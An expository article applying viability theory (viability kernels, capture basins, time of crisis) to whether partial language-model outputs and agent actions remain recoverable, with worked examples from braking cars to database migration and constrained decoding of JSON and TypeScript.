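# Recoverability of partial AI outputs and actions as a viability problem

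## Viability kernels and capture basins

Viability theory is a branch of control mathematics, the study of how to steer systems that change over time. The viability kernel is the set of situations from which a system can stay within given limits forever, and the capture basin is the set from which it can reach a goal without breaking those limits on the way. Either set may leave out some situations within the limits, since a system can be well within them and already have no way of staying there.

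A car braking towards a wall shows why. It is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 kilometres per hour), cannot swerve, and can slow by at most 8 metres per second every second. A car at speed v that brakes at rate a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop, here 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 metres. If the driver brakes fully 25 metres from the wall, the car stops just as its bumper reaches it. If the driver waits until 24 metres, the car hits the wall two seconds later at 4 metres per second. During those two seconds, an observer who checks only whether the car has crashed will find nothing wrong.

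A car that has hit the wall has failed. A car that has not yet hit it is viable if the driver can still keep it from ever crashing, and doomed if it will crash whatever the driver does. Which of these applies depends on both the car's speed and its distance from the wall. At 24 metres from the wall, a car travelling at 10 metres per second is viable because it needs 6.25 metres to stop, but a car travelling at 30 metres per second is doomed because it needs 56.25. The boundary between viable and doomed is the curve where distance equals v²/16.

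A controller can cross this border without ever taking a step that leads straight to failure. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) points out that a controller which only avoids failure at each step may reach a state where no step avoids it. Looking a little further ahead does not solve the problem. Suppose the car's computer checks whether a crash will happen within the next second. At 24 metres from the wall it finds none, even with the brakes off, because the car covers only 20 metres in that time. But even if the car brakes fully from that point, after one second it is 8 metres from the wall, still moving at 12 metres per second, and needs another 9 metres to stop.

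### Definitions

The *state* of a system is everything about its present situation that affects what can happen next. For the car, that means its distance from the wall and its speed. An *action* is anything the controller can choose at a given moment, which here is how hard to brake or accelerate. The *dynamics* are the rule that turns a state and an action into the next state. The *constraint set* K contains the acceptable states, and any state outside it is a failure. Many problems also have a *target set* T, which lies inside K and contains the acceptable end states. If the driver wants to park between 2 and 5 metres from the wall, T consists of the states with speed zero and a distance in that range.

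Let xₜ be the state at step t, uₜ the action at that step and f the dynamics, so that

xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, uₜ).

The *viability kernel* of K is the set of states from which some choice of actions keeps the system inside K for ever:

Viab(K) = { x₀ ∈ K : there are actions u₀, u₁, u₂, … such that xₜ ∈ K for every t ≥ 0 }.

The *capture basin* of T is the set of states from which some choice of actions brings the system into T after finitely many steps, without leaving K before then:

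Capt(K, T) = { x₀ ∈ K : there exist N ≥ 0 and actions u₀, …, u_{N−1} such that x_N ∈ T and xₜ ∈ K for every t ≤ N }.

These are the discrete-time definitions from *Viability and Capturability*, a chapter of Aubin, Bayen and Saint-Pierre's textbook (2011), in slightly simpler notation. Both require only that at least one good course of action exist, not that it be likely or that the controller know what it is.

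The two sets differ in the parking example. At 20 metres per second and 26 metres from the wall, the car can still avoid a crash, so it is in the viability kernel. But it can stop at most 1 metre from the wall, and without a reverse gear it can stay there safely for ever but never park. At that speed, the car must be at least 27 metres from the wall to be in the capture basin.

The *regulation map*, as Aubin and colleagues define it, assigns to each state in the kernel the actions that lead to another state in the kernel. In discrete time, any rule that always picks its action from this map keeps the system in K for ever. Safety filters rely on this fact when they let a controller act freely until it proposes an action with no safe continuation. The regulation map also shows how much choice is left in each state, which the kernel does not. Heim and Spröwitz (2018), in *Beyond Basins of Attraction*,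 compared two simulated running legs, one with a linear spring and one whose stiffness varied as it bent. Both had the same set of viable states, but the second had many more viable actions in those states, which leaves a controller more room for error.

Disturbances, rather than the system's own controller, sometimes determine what happens next. For these cases, Aubin and colleagues define the *invariance kernel*, the set of states from which *every* possible course of events stays inside K. A car on a road with unpredictable patches of ice needs something like this stricter guarantee, because at 25 metres it is not enough that the tyres might grip.

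The formulas count time in steps, which is exact for a game of chess but only approximate for a moving car, and a careless approximation can change the answer. Aubin and colleagues illustrate this with a standard equation for population growth, x′ = rx(1 − x), where x is the population as a share of its maximum. In continuous time, every population that starts between 0 and 1 stays there. Under the similar-looking step rule xₙ₊₁ = rxₙ(1 − xₙ), with r above 4, the viability kernel of the same interval shrinks to a Cantor set, an infinite set of points that contains no interval. A proper discretization of the original equation avoids this problem.

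### Origins

The French mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin started the theory in 1976 by translating the title of the biologist Jacques Monod's book *Chance and Necessity* into mathematics. According to *Viability Theory* (Aubin, Bayen and Saint-Pierre, 2011), "chance" became a rule that gives each state a set of possible directions of change, and "necessity" became the requirement that the state remain in K at every instant. Aubin had in mind living things and economies, which have to keep within limits such as scarce supplies and often have no single quantity to maximise. *A Nontechnical Presentation of Viability Theory* (Aubin, 1982) explained the subject to outsiders. *The Viability Kernel Algorithm for Computing Value Functions* (Aubin and Frankowska, 1995) traces the viability kernel to a 1985 meeting in honour of the mathematician Ky Fan and to Aubin's paper for that meeting, *Smooth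 and Heavy Solutions to Control Problems* (1985). Part of the idea is older. Henri Poincaré had used the word "shadow" for the doomed states, the points of a set from which a system must leave it in finite time. Aubin's *Viability Tubes and the Target Problem* (1987) addressed targets, and in the early 1990s Hélène Frankowska, Marc Quincampoix, Patrick Saint-Pierre and others worked out how to compute kernels. In 1995 their programs ran on personal computers for problems with few dimensions.

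### Computing the two sets

The definition of the kernel mentions infinitely many steps, which no computer can check one after another. A test that looks one step ahead gets round this. In discrete time, a set of states is viable if every state in it has at least one action that leads back into the set. Aubin and colleagues call this a tautology, and it is: whoever can always take one more safe step can go on for ever. (For continuous time the corresponding theorem is hard.) So the kernel can be found by starting with all of K and deleting whatever fails the test:

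K₀ = K

Kₙ₊₁ = { x ∈ Kₙ : some action u gives f(x, u) ∈ Kₙ }

Deleting a state may leave other states with no safe action, because their only one led to the deleted state, so the procedure repeats until a round deletes nothing. A state deleted in round n can survive at most n − 1 more steps.

The capture basin grows in the opposite direction, from the target outwards:

T₀ = T

Tₙ₊₁ = Tₙ together with { x ∈ K : some action u gives f(x, u) ∈ Tₙ }

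After n rounds the set contains every state that can reach the target within n steps.

In this example, a tireless canoeist on a small river can be in six acceptable places, which together form K. The target is the jetty, and going over the waterfall is failure.

| Place | Where the canoeist can be next |
|---|---|
| Open river | Side channel, pool or rapids |
| Side channel | Side channel (by holding position) or jetty |
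| Pool | Pool (by paddling against the current) or rapids |
| Rapids | Brink |
| Brink | Waterfall |
| Jetty | Jetty |

The kernel iteration starts with all six places on the list. Round 1 removes the brink, because its only exit is the waterfall. Round 2 removes the rapids, which stayed on the list in round 1 because the brink was still on it when that round began. In round 3, every remaining place has a move that stays on the list. The canoeist can go from the open river to the side channel, and can stay put in the other three places. The kernel is therefore the open river, the side channel, the pool and the jetty.

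The basin iteration starts with only the jetty. Round 1 adds the side channel, round 2 adds the open river, and round 3 adds nothing, because the pool leads only to itself and the rapids. The two results compare as follows.

| Place | In the viability kernel? | In the capture basin? |
|---|---|---|
| Open river | Yes | Yes |
| Side channel | Yes | Yes |
| Pool | Yes | No |
| Rapids | No | No |
| Brink | No | No |
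| Jetty | Yes | Yes |

The canoeist in the pool can paddle there forever without coming to harm, but will never land. Kittel, Koch and colleagues (2017), in *Operationalization of Topology of Sustainable Management to Estimate Qualitatively Different Regions*, call such regions backwaters. Their paper is about the climate and the world economy, but they illustrate the term with ducklings on a river, which can hold their place in calm water below a waterfall but cannot swim back up it to the nest.

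A canoeist who holds position in the side channel at every step also never lands, even though the side channel belongs to both sets. Staying inside the capture basin is not enough to reach the target, because the canoeist also has to make progress. Any rule that lowers the round number at each step will bring the canoeist to the jetty, such as moving from the open river (round 2) to the side channel (round 1) and then to the jetty (round 0).

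In this example the basin lies wholly inside the kernel, but only because one can stay at the jetty. Kittel and colleagues state that if the system can stay in the target set forever, every state in the capture basin is also viable. If the jetty were about to collapse into the waterfall, it would still be in its own capture basin but no longer in the kernel. Whether this matters depends on the problem, since someone who only has to deliver a parcel to the jetty may not care if the jetty collapses afterwards.

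Sources also differ on whether a system can recover from failure. Massiani and colleagues treat failure as final, which suits a crashed car. Kittel and colleagues allow a system to pass through undesirable states and return, which creates a dilemma absent from the river example above. From some states, the system can either remain in acceptable states forever through constant effort, or cross unacceptable ones to reach a region where it stays safe without effort. The capture basin as defined here excludes the crossing because the whole path must stay in K. This exclusion depends on a choice about what counts as acceptable, which cannot be derived from the mathematics.

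### Exact answers and large state spaces

For a system with finitely many states and actions, both iterations give exact answers. Every round except the last deletes or adds at least one state, so both end after at most one round per state, plus a final round to confirm that nothing changes.

With infinitely many states, the basin iteration may never finish, although it reaches every state in the basin in some round. The kernel iteration can wrongly keep a state that is outside the kernel. For example, a state may have infinitely many actions, where action n leads to a sequence of states that ends in failure after n steps. The system can survive for any finite number of steps from that state, so no round deletes it, even though every action eventually leads to failure. The theory excludes such cases with technical conditions on the dynamics. For continuous quantities such as distance and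 speed, the usual method is to lay a grid over the state space and treat each grid point as a state. Saint-Pierre's algorithm uses this method, and its result approaches the true kernel as the grid becomes finer, as Lhommeau, Jaulin and Hardouin (2011) note.

Grids become impractical as the number of dimensions grows. Heim and Spröwitz used a grid of 800 by 800 points for their running models, which had one number for the state (the height of each hop) and one for the action (the angle at which the leg lands). That makes 640,000 combinations, which a computer can handle easily. Four such axes would give about 410 billion combinations, and six would give about 260 million billion. Aubin and colleagues report that the tables become very large at four or five dimensions. Heim and Spröwitz reported in 2018 that approximate methods generally reach six to ten dimensions for special classes of systems.

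An alternative is to simulate the system from a given state, trying out courses of action to see whether any of them ends well. This needs far less memory than a grid, but Aubin and colleagues list two drawbacks. The number of possible courses from a single state soon becomes huge, and a simulation stops after finitely many steps, so it cannot show that a system will stay within its limits for ever. A single run that reaches the target does, however, prove that its starting state is in the capture basin. Runs that miss the target prove very little unless they cover every possibility. Some researchers therefore estimate kernels from experience instead of computing them.

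How much computing the kernel helps depends on the size of the doomed region, which varies between systems. In Heim and Spröwitz's running models, the region was almost empty. Except in corner cases, a runner that could avoid falling on the next step could avoid falling for good, so the naive one-step rule works nearly as well as the kernel for such a system. By contrast, the doomed region for the car at 20 metres per second is 25 metres deep.

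### Language models and agents

A language model is a program that takes a piece of text and computes how probable each possible next *token* is. A token is a unit of text, such as a short word, part of a longer word or a punctuation mark. To write an answer, software gives the model the user's request (the *prompt*), picks one token according to the computed probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. It repeats this until it picks a special token that marks the end or the text reaches a length limit. In ordinary generation, the software doesn't remove or change a token after adding it, so all later text has to continue from it.

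The terms of viability theory apply directly to text generation. The state is the prompt and the tokens so far, an action is the choice of the next token, and the dynamics append that token to the state. The model and the method of picking tokens together form a *policy*, a rule that chooses an action in each state. Since an answer has to end, the capture basin usually matters more than the kernel. For example, an answer that begins with a promise to list every prime number before concluding can continue correctly forever but can never finish correctly, so it is in the viability kernel but outside the capture basin.

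A length limit makes the number of possible texts finite, so in principle the iterations would give exact answers. In practice they can't be run, because there are too many texts to tabulate. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ texts of 100 tokens, roughly the length of a paragraph.

An *agent* is a language model that can also act through tools. The model writes a request in an agreed format, for example to search the web, run a program or send an email. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the model's text, and the model continues from there. The state now includes files, bank accounts and other people's inboxes, most of which the agent sees only in part. The agent's actions alone no longer determine the next state, since a website may be down or a colleague may reply unexpectedly. To be sure of staying within K, the agent needs an action that remains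 safe under every possible response. This guarantee combines the "some action" of the viability kernel with the "every course of events" of the invariance kernel.

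## What it means for a partial output or action to be recoverable

A partial output or a half-finished task is *recoverable* if at least one acceptable continuation exists from its present state. Whether one exists depends on the available actions, the standard of acceptability, the budget and who continues.

Suppose a language model has to summarise a medical trial in at most 50 words, including the main result and the main side effect. After 49 words it has described only the patients and the method. One word is too few for both facts, so the summary is not recoverable. It would be recoverable if the software let the model delete its last sentence, or if the limit were 80 words. If the client wanted only the patients and the method, the summary would already be acceptable. When few words remain, recoverability can also depend on who continues the summary. With four words left, an editor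 could write "Deaths halved; nausea common", while a model that always writes full sentences would exceed the limit.

In symbols, let A be the available actions, K and T the constraint and target sets that express the standard, B the budget (in tokens, steps, time or money) and Π the set of policies that may continue. A state x is recoverable if some policy π in Π, using only actions in A, can bring the system from x into T within B without leaving K. Where chance plays a part, a probability is more informative than a yes or no:

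V_π(x) = Pr[the system reaches T within B without leaving K, starting from x and following π].

This is the *policy-relative recoverability* of x.

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, measured this probability for agents that repair software. They gave an agent built on a 27-billion-parameter model 150 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems with tests, and allowed it up to 100 steps for each. For 47 failed runs, they rebuilt the computer's exact state at intermediate steps, let the agent continue from there many times with the steps it had left, and counted the successes. They defined the point of no return as the step from which they could be 95 per cent confident that the agent's chance of success stayed below 15 per cent, and found one in all 47 runs. Reaching this point does not prove that success was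 impossible, since even 24 failures in 24 attempts are compatible with a success rate of about 10 per cent.

The step budget affected the results. About 31 per cent of the continuations ended because the agent ran out of steps. When Shen and colleagues gave the agent all 100 steps again on ten of the runs, the largest drop in its chances of success stayed within three steps of its old position in six runs and came later in the other four. For a weaker agent with 9 billion parameters, which succeeded on 34 per cent of its first attempts at the tasks against 68 per cent for the larger agent, the drop came later in all ten. Shen and colleagues did not give either agent the other's half-finished runs, so the experiment does not show how many of them a better successor could have saved.

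### Texts that end and agents that keep running

When a text must end, the capture basin is the right set, and the standard has two parts. Some requirements apply only at the end and belong in the target set T. It is fine for a half-written program to lack a closing bracket, or for the first line of a reply to leave the question unanswered. Other requirements apply throughout and belong in the constraint set K. For example, *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) defines harmful text so that if a text is harmful, every longer text that begins with it is also harmful.

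An agent that keeps a website running has to keep certain conditions true, such as that the site responds and the account is not overdrawn, rather than reach a final state. The right set for it is the viability kernel. Many agents need both sets because they finish one job after another. The target of each job should then contain only states inside the kernel, so that spending the whole month's money to finish today's job does not count as success.

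### Four claims and a token tree

Someone who says that a half-written answer "can still end well" may mean any of four things.

| Claim | What it means |
|---|---|
| Success is possible | Some continuation is acceptable |
| Success is probable | The policy in charge will probably produce an acceptable continuation |
| Success is unavoidable | Every continuation is acceptable |
| Success is robust | Some policy reaches an acceptable end whatever disturbances occur |

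Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia, and the model has written "The capital of Australia is Sydney". The finished sentence is acceptable if it correctly names the capital. The table lists every continuation in a small tree. The probabilities are invented, and each phrase counts as a single token.

| Next token | Probability | Then | Probability | Whole continuation | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
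| "." | 0.90 | (end) | 1 | 0.900 | No |
| "and" | 0.08 | "lies on the coast." | 1 | 0.080 | No |
| "'s" | 0.02 | "business district." | 0.75 | 0.015 | No |
| "'s" | 0.02 | "neighbour Canberra." | 0.25 | 0.005 | Yes |

Success is possible, because the last row is a correct answer. It is neither probable nor unavoidable, because the model will write that answer only once in 200 attempts. It is also not robust if the connection may drop at any moment, because the reader may be left with "The capital of Australia is Sydney".

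Unavoidable success implies the other three. Probable success and robust success each imply that success is possible, but neither implies the other. A policy may usually succeed but fail under a rare disturbance, and a robust policy may exist while a worse one is in use.

*A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) is about robots whose policy is a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The paper distinguishes *support*, whether the policy has any chance of completing the task safely after an action, from *magnitude*, how much chance it has, weighted by reward and cost. A *safe dead end* is an action that passes a check of the next movement but leaves this policy no chance of completing the task safely, though another controller might still succeed from there.

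Support alone is a weak test for language models. The usual formula for turning a model's scores into probabilities gives every token at least a tiny chance, so nearly every ending has some chance too. But the software often discards unlikely tokens before picking one, which can make some endings impossible. If it discarded every token below 5 per cent in the tree above, "'s" would disappear and the chance of a correct answer would fall from 0.005 to zero.

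Those tiny chances also mean that success is rarely unavoidable. Nazeri and colleagues point out that a model's probability of producing harmful text is seldom exactly zero. For one prompt, they found no harmful answers in their samples at a temperature of 0.7 and four at 1.0. Raising the temperature makes unlikely tokens more likely. A sample with no harmful answers therefore does not show that every continuation is acceptable.

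A tolerance for failure can apply to each step or to the whole run. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) defines the kernel by requiring that failure be avoidable with probability one. It also discusses a looser rule, which lets a policy give unviable actions a total probability of at most δ in each state. The risk accumulates over a run, so a policy that gives unviable actions a 1 per cent probability at each of 100 steps has only a 37 per cent chance of never taking one.

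Robust success requires a single policy that works against every disturbance, even if each disturbance has a good response of its own. Suppose a driver must choose between two tunnels, one of which is closed, without knowing which. Taking the open tunnel would succeed, but the driver has no policy that guarantees choosing it. If the driver can hear the traffic news first, listening and then taking the open tunnel works whichever one is closed. Viability theorists study such requirements as *guaranteed viability*, and *Collective management of environmental commons with multiple usages* (Alvarez, Zaleski and colleagues, 2023) applies the concept to shared natural resources.

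### Migrating a database

An agent must move an online shop's records from an old database to a new one. It plans to copy the records, verify the copy, switch the shop to the new database and delete the old one. The constraint set K requires that every record exist somewhere at all times. The target set T contains the states in which the shop runs on the new database, the new database holds every record, and the old one is gone. There is no backup. The copying program silently drops 2 per cent of the records, and the agent skips the verification.

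| After the agent has | Can it restore the starting state? | Is the task recoverable? |
|---|---|---|
| Copied the records | Yes, by deleting the copy | Yes, by copying the missing records |
| Switched the shop | Not without losing orders placed since the switch | Yes, by copying the missing records |
| Deleted the old database | No | No |

The deletion cannot be undone. It would have been just as irreversible if the copy had been complete, but it would then have finished the task. The switch shows the same difference in a milder form, since the agent can no longer simply go back but can still correct the problem.

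A task can also be reversible but unrecoverable, because even a valid restore point may offer no valid way to continue. Suppose the old server shuts down permanently at midnight and a full copy takes six hours. At seven in the evening, the agent finds that its copy is useless. It can delete the copy and return to its starting state, but the remaining five hours are too few to make another. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) separates the choice of which state to restore from the choice of what to do next. An agent may retry, roll back, resume, make a new plan, or halt and call for help.

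All four parameters affect the answer. A backup would add an action that could undo the deletion. If the shop could do without the missing records, the standard would be lower, and a later shutdown would give the agent a larger budget. An agent that keeps rerunning the faulty program will never finish a task that a database administrator could. If the agent has no permission to delete anything, it can keep both databases running forever, so its state is in the viability kernel but outside the capture basin.

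Whether a partial output or action has caused harm yet is a poor guide to whether it is recoverable. While both databases exist, a customer whose own record survived can't tell a faulty copy from a perfect one. Similarly, Shen and colleagues found that in 35 of their coding agents' 47 failed runs, the largest drop in the agent's chance of success came at or before its first edit to the code. In one run, a search for files at step 6 led the agent to the wrong part of a program. The search changed no code, but the agent succeeded in 9 of 32 continuations from just before it and in none of 32 from just after. Success was still possible, since a different programmer could have ignored the search result, but it had become very unlikely for this agent.

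Reading the transcript did not reliably reveal such moments. Shen and colleagues asked four AI models to mark the first mistake in each failed run, then measured the agent's chances of success just before and just after 95 of the marked steps. The chances did not drop at 64 of those steps.

### Time of crisis and the cost of restoration

Sometimes every route to the target passes through unacceptable states. Suppose K also requires that the shop can always take orders, but the agent has to close it while copying the last 10,000 orders at 100 per second. The migration is then unrecoverable before it begins because no route avoids the closure, even though the closure would last only 100 seconds rather than forever.

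Doyen and Saint-Pierre (1997), in *Scale of viability and minimal time of crisis*, introduced a measure for such cases. The *minimal time of crisis* of a state is the least total time that the system must spend outside K, over all the courses it can take from there:

θ(x₀) = min over all courses x(·) from x₀ of the total time during which x(t) ∉ K.

The minimal time of crisis is zero for states in the viability kernel. Doyen and Saint-Pierre proved that computing it is itself a viability problem with one more dimension. The extra dimension can be pictured as a time allowance that runs down whenever the system is outside K, and the system now fails only if the allowance drops below zero. The minimal time of crisis is the smallest allowance with which the system can avoid failure forever. For the shop, it is 100 seconds.

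The measure depends only on how long a crisis lasts, so a second just outside K adds as much to it as a second far outside. It also differs from the time needed to reach the viability kernel, and *Minimal time crisis versus minimum time to reach a viability kernel* compares the two in a predator-prey model. A system may spend time in acceptable states before it reaches the kernel, and this period counts toward the time to reach the kernel but not toward the time in crisis.

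Martin (2004), in *The Cost of Restoration as a Way of Defining Resilience*, used the time of crisis to define *resilience*, the ability to keep or regain a property after a disturbance. Resilience concerns the states that a disturbance could put a system in, whereas recoverability concerns the state it is in now. Martin defines resilience as the inverse of the lowest cost of restoring the property after the worst anticipated disturbance. Resilience is infinite if the disturbance leaves the property intact, since the cost is then zero, and it is zero if nothing can restore the property in the time allowed.

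Martin's example is a lake surrounded by farms. Phosphorus from the fields can turn clear water murky, and phosphorus released from the lake bed can then keep it murky. The constraint set K requires clear water and enough fertiliser use for the farms to make a profit. A manager can lower the phosphorus input, but only gradually. From some states in K, the lake will turn murky or the farms will lose money whatever the manager does. Some of those lakes can become clear again within the time allowed, and others never do. Under the definitions used here, both kinds of lake have failed, but they differ in their cost of restoration.

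The best way to restore the lake depends on what counts as a harm. If the farms must never lose money, the best policy is to cut the phosphorus input as fast as permitted to the lowest profitable level and hold it there. If Martin instead weighs the farms' losses against the time the lake spends murky, the best policy is to cut the input below that level for a while, then raise it.

Martin lists six things on which resilience depends: the state, the objective, the anticipated disturbances, the cost, the available controls and the time scale. In recoverability, the controls correspond to the actions, the objective to the standard, and the time scale to the budget. Nothing on the list corresponds to who continues the work, because Martin always assumes the lowest-cost course and calls the resulting cost the most optimistic prediction. *Extending the viability theory framework of resilience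 to uncertain dynamics* makes a similar assumption for systems governed partly by chance. It defines resilience as the highest probability, under any strategy, of reaching within a time limit a state where the property is likely to last.

### The argument for viability as a safety criterion

The case for judging safety by recoverability has four premises.

1. A criterion for choosing actions should rule out any step that makes an avoidable failure unavoidable.
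2. Some states are acceptable now although every continuation from them fails.
3. A check that looks only at whether the next state is acceptable will therefore permit some of these steps.
4. From every recoverable state, some action either finishes the task or leads to another recoverable state.

An agent in a recoverable state should therefore choose only actions that keep it recoverable. This rule forbids every action that makes failure certain, and no others. Massiani and colleagues accordingly call the viability kernel the largest safe set.

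The first premise is a value judgement, since it puts avoiding failure ahead of whatever the forbidden steps might have gained. The braking car example establishes the second, and the third follows from it. The fourth follows from the definition if the agent's actions alone determine what happens next. Once a state is unrecoverable, the rule cannot guide the agent's choice, because every action fails the test. The agent can still rank its options by time of crisis or restoration cost.

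A language model can usually rescue an ordinary factual answer by adding "Everything above is wrong" and starting again, as long as there is room. "The capital of Australia is Sydney. Sorry, it is Canberra" is clumsy but serves most readers. Recoverability is therefore an almost empty concept for such answers if it only requires that a good continuation exists, and it is more useful to ask whether the model will produce one. Under Nazeri and colleagues' definition, a correction cannot rescue harmful text, because working instructions for a weapon remain harmful when an apology follows them. A correction also fails when a person or program acts on the text before it arrives, as when software runs each command as soon as the model writes it.

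The standard of acceptability may also be vague or disputed. Nazeri and colleagues accept that nobody can list every harmful text, so they rely on an outside judge, which may be a list of banned words, a trained classifier or a human moderator. Different judges will draw different boundaries. We cannot use viability theory to decide which is right, but we can use it to work out what meeting a proposed standard would involve. In Martin's lake model, the kernel is empty if the limit on phosphorus in the water is too low for the amount of fertiliser that the farms need. No policy can then satisfy both the lake manager and the farmers for long, which they could not tell from either requirement alone. A claim that a text is recoverable, like a claim that it is safe, means little until someone states the standard.

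A good continuation may exist that nobody will find, so possible success is not a sufficient test of recoverability. A better test is to estimate V_π for the policy that will actually continue. This estimate can help decide whether to continue or restart. Shen and colleagues compared continuing a failing run with starting afresh on the remaining steps. At the points where their measurements favoured a restart, 39 per cent of 240 fresh runs succeeded, against an estimated 26 per cent for continuing. However, the estimate applies only to one policy, so a low value may mean that the task is lost, or only that the agent should hand it to someone more capable.

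A separate difficulty is that the agent may not know which state it is in. *Decision Sufficiency of Learned Representation Interfaces for Safe Generative Control* (Li and Shen, 2026) illustrates this with three situations that look identical to a controller that must choose whether a language model asks a question, declines or assists.

| Situation | Ask | Decline | Assist |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Acceptable | Failure | Acceptable |
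| Second | Acceptable | Acceptable | Failure |
| Third | Failure | Acceptable | Acceptable |

Each of the three situations has two acceptable responses. Any two situations have one in common, but no response is acceptable in all three. Choosing at random with equal chances fails a third of the time in each situation. Li and Shen also measured the effect of missing information on a small language model, SmolLM2, whose responses two people had rated. They compared a controller that knew the full situation with one that saw only the rules in force and two on/off signals from inside the model. Even when it used those signals as well as possible, the second controller's average loss was 0.03 to 0.12 higher on a scale from 0 to 1, so better training could not have closed the gap.

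The definition can accommodate this if it applies to every state the agent might be in. A group of states that look alike to the agent is recoverable if a single policy, which may include gathering more information, ends acceptably from all of them. In the database migration, deleting the old database is right if the copy is complete but disastrous if it is not, so the agent needs a policy that verifies the copy first, which is right in both cases. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a more cautious definition for agents that learn a model of their surroundings. It counts a state as viable only if some policy can, with high probability, keep the system safe and predictable to the model for a set time. This excludes many states at first and fewer as the model improves, and the protection depends on how accurate the model's predictions are.

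Finally, an agent can keep its options open without achieving anything good. An agent that never deletes the old database avoids the risk of losing records but never finishes the job. Nguyen and colleagues measured a similar effect in simulated household robots. One method chose among likely movements partly by scoring the safety of the next few. It reduced the penalty score for unsafe events by 36 to 88 per cent across six settings, but the robots completed 3.5 to 20.3 percentage points fewer of their tasks. Requiring the agent to stay in the capture basin and make progress there rules out safety by inaction. This requirement does not determine which of several acceptable endings is best. It also does not rule out harmful goals, since a thief's plan can be recoverable by the thief's own standard.

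Recoverability therefore works better as a limit on the choice of actions than as the goal. *Continuation-Performance Decomposition in Dynamic Games with Irreversible Failure* (2026) separates the two by first determining whether a process can continue and then comparing how well it performs, because after a final failure there is nothing left to compare. Massiani and colleagues proved that a single score can sometimes serve both purposes. Under mild assumptions about the system, any sufficiently large finite penalty for failure ensures that a controller with the highest total score avoids failure wherever it can and performs its task as well as that limit allows. The proof applies to optimal controllers, and the smallest sufficient penalty is often impossible to compute.

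## Checking that a partial output can still satisfy formal rules

When a formal rule defines which outputs are acceptable, a computer can often decide exactly whether a partial text is recoverable. A formal rule is one that a program can check on the finished text. Programming languages have such rules, as do data formats like JSON, in which curly brackets enclose named fields, as in `{"name": "Ada", "age": 36}`. A partial text, or prefix, is *completable* if adding some further text would satisfy the rule. For example, `{"name": "Ada"` is completable, but `{"name": ]` is not, because JSON requires a value after the colon.

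*Constrained decoding* uses this test to keep a language model's output completable while the model writes. It adds two steps to ordinary generation, between computing the probabilities for the next token and picking one:

1. A checker works out which tokens would leave the text completable.
2. The software *masks* all other tokens, which means that it sets their probabilities to zero, and scales up the rest so that they add up to one.

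The software may pick the end marker only if the text already satisfies the rule.

The completable prefixes form a capture basin too large to list text by text, but a formal rule makes most differences between texts irrelevant. The same continuations are valid after `{"name": "Ada"` and `{"name": "Grace"`, so the checker can treat them as one state. An *automaton* does this with a limited number of states and a table that gives the next state for each character it reads. Asadulaev (2026), in *Breaking the Space Barrier and its Application to Language Model Inference*, turned a *schema*, a list of the fields that a JSON record must contain, into an automaton with 104 states. The basin iteration is quick for so few states, and Asadulaev's software deletes every state that has no route to a valid end. A token is then allowed if the automaton still has a state to move to after reading it. Testing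 all 248,000 tokens in the vocabulary took at most 0.018 milliseconds on a laptop, while the model needed 7 to 15 milliseconds for each step.

Formats with unlimited nesting, such as brackets inside brackets, need an automaton with a *stack*, a list of the brackets still open.

### Sound and complete monitors

Many errors in code have nothing to do with where the brackets go. A program may be grammatical and still use a variable that does not exist. Nagy, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ChopChop*, presented a tool for enforcing rules about what the parts of a program mean. They call the checker a *monitor* and distinguish two properties that it may have. Write Φ for the rule and xy for the text x followed by the text y. Then:

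- x is completable if there is some y for which Φ(xy) holds.
- A monitor is *sound* if every prefix it accepts is completable.
- A monitor is *complete* if it accepts every completable prefix.

An unsound monitor lets the model write partial texts that no continuation can make valid, and an incomplete one forbids some texts that could have been completed validly. Neither fault lets an invalid output through if the software also checks the finished text. Nagy and colleagues proved that a complete monitor never rules out a valid output or makes it less probable under two common sampling methods, both of which pick only from the most probable tokens.

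Their introductory example is a rule that the output must be a sum of odd integers with an even total.

| Prefix | Completable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 1+1 is valid |
| 1+2 | Yes | 1+221 is valid, with a total of 222 |
| 1+2+ | No | The 2 is now a finished number, and it is even |
| 1+1+1 | Yes | 1+1+1+1 is valid |

The monitor has to consider all of the infinitely many possible continuations of "1+2". A checker that judged "1+2" as a finished text would reject it, since 2 is even and the total is odd.

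ChopChop represents a prefix's possible completions with a finite description that refers to itself. For example, a sum is either an integer or a shorter sum followed by a plus sign and an integer. After "1+2", the description covers both the case where 2 is a complete number and the case where it is the first digit of a longer one. The user supplies filters that act on this description rather than on individual texts. Suppose one filter keeps only numbers that end in an odd digit, and another keeps only even totals. The first rules out 2 as a complete number, but 2 can still begin a longer odd number, and 1 plus any odd number is even, so the prefix can be completed. After "1+2+", the 2 must be a complete number, so the first filter rules out every completion.

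### Type-safe code

Most programming languages give each value a *type*, such as number or text, and many will not translate ("compile") a program that uses a value of the wrong type. An ordinary type checker cannot serve as a monitor for partial programs, because it checks finished ones. It may reject `1 + myString`, which adds a number to text, even though the model could still continue with `.length` to add the text's length instead.

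Mündler, He and colleagues (2025), in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, built a monitor for a large part of TypeScript. The monitor is a *prefix automaton*, which means that a valid program can still be completed from every state it can reach. Programs can introduce new variables and types without limit, so nobody can list all the states beforehand and remove those that lead to no valid program. The monitor creates states as the text grows, and each time searches for a way to complete the program.

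Suppose the program so far ends in `parseInt(num`. The function `parseInt` requires a string, and `num` is a number. Closing the bracket here would be an error, but the prefix may still be completable if some operation turns a number into a string. The monitor searches a graph whose nodes are types and whose edges are operations. It finds that accessing a number's `toString` member gives a function, and that calling this function gives a string. The monitor therefore accepts `.toString()` and rejects `, 10)`, which CodeLlama 34B wrote when unconstrained.

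Chains of such operations can continue forever, so the search skips very complicated types. This makes the monitor sound but incomplete. The TypeScript monitor that Nagy and colleagues wrote for ChopChop is instead complete but unsound. When it cannot yet determine whether an expression will have the right type, it lets the model continue. If ChopChop later finds that no next token works, it removes the last token and tries another.

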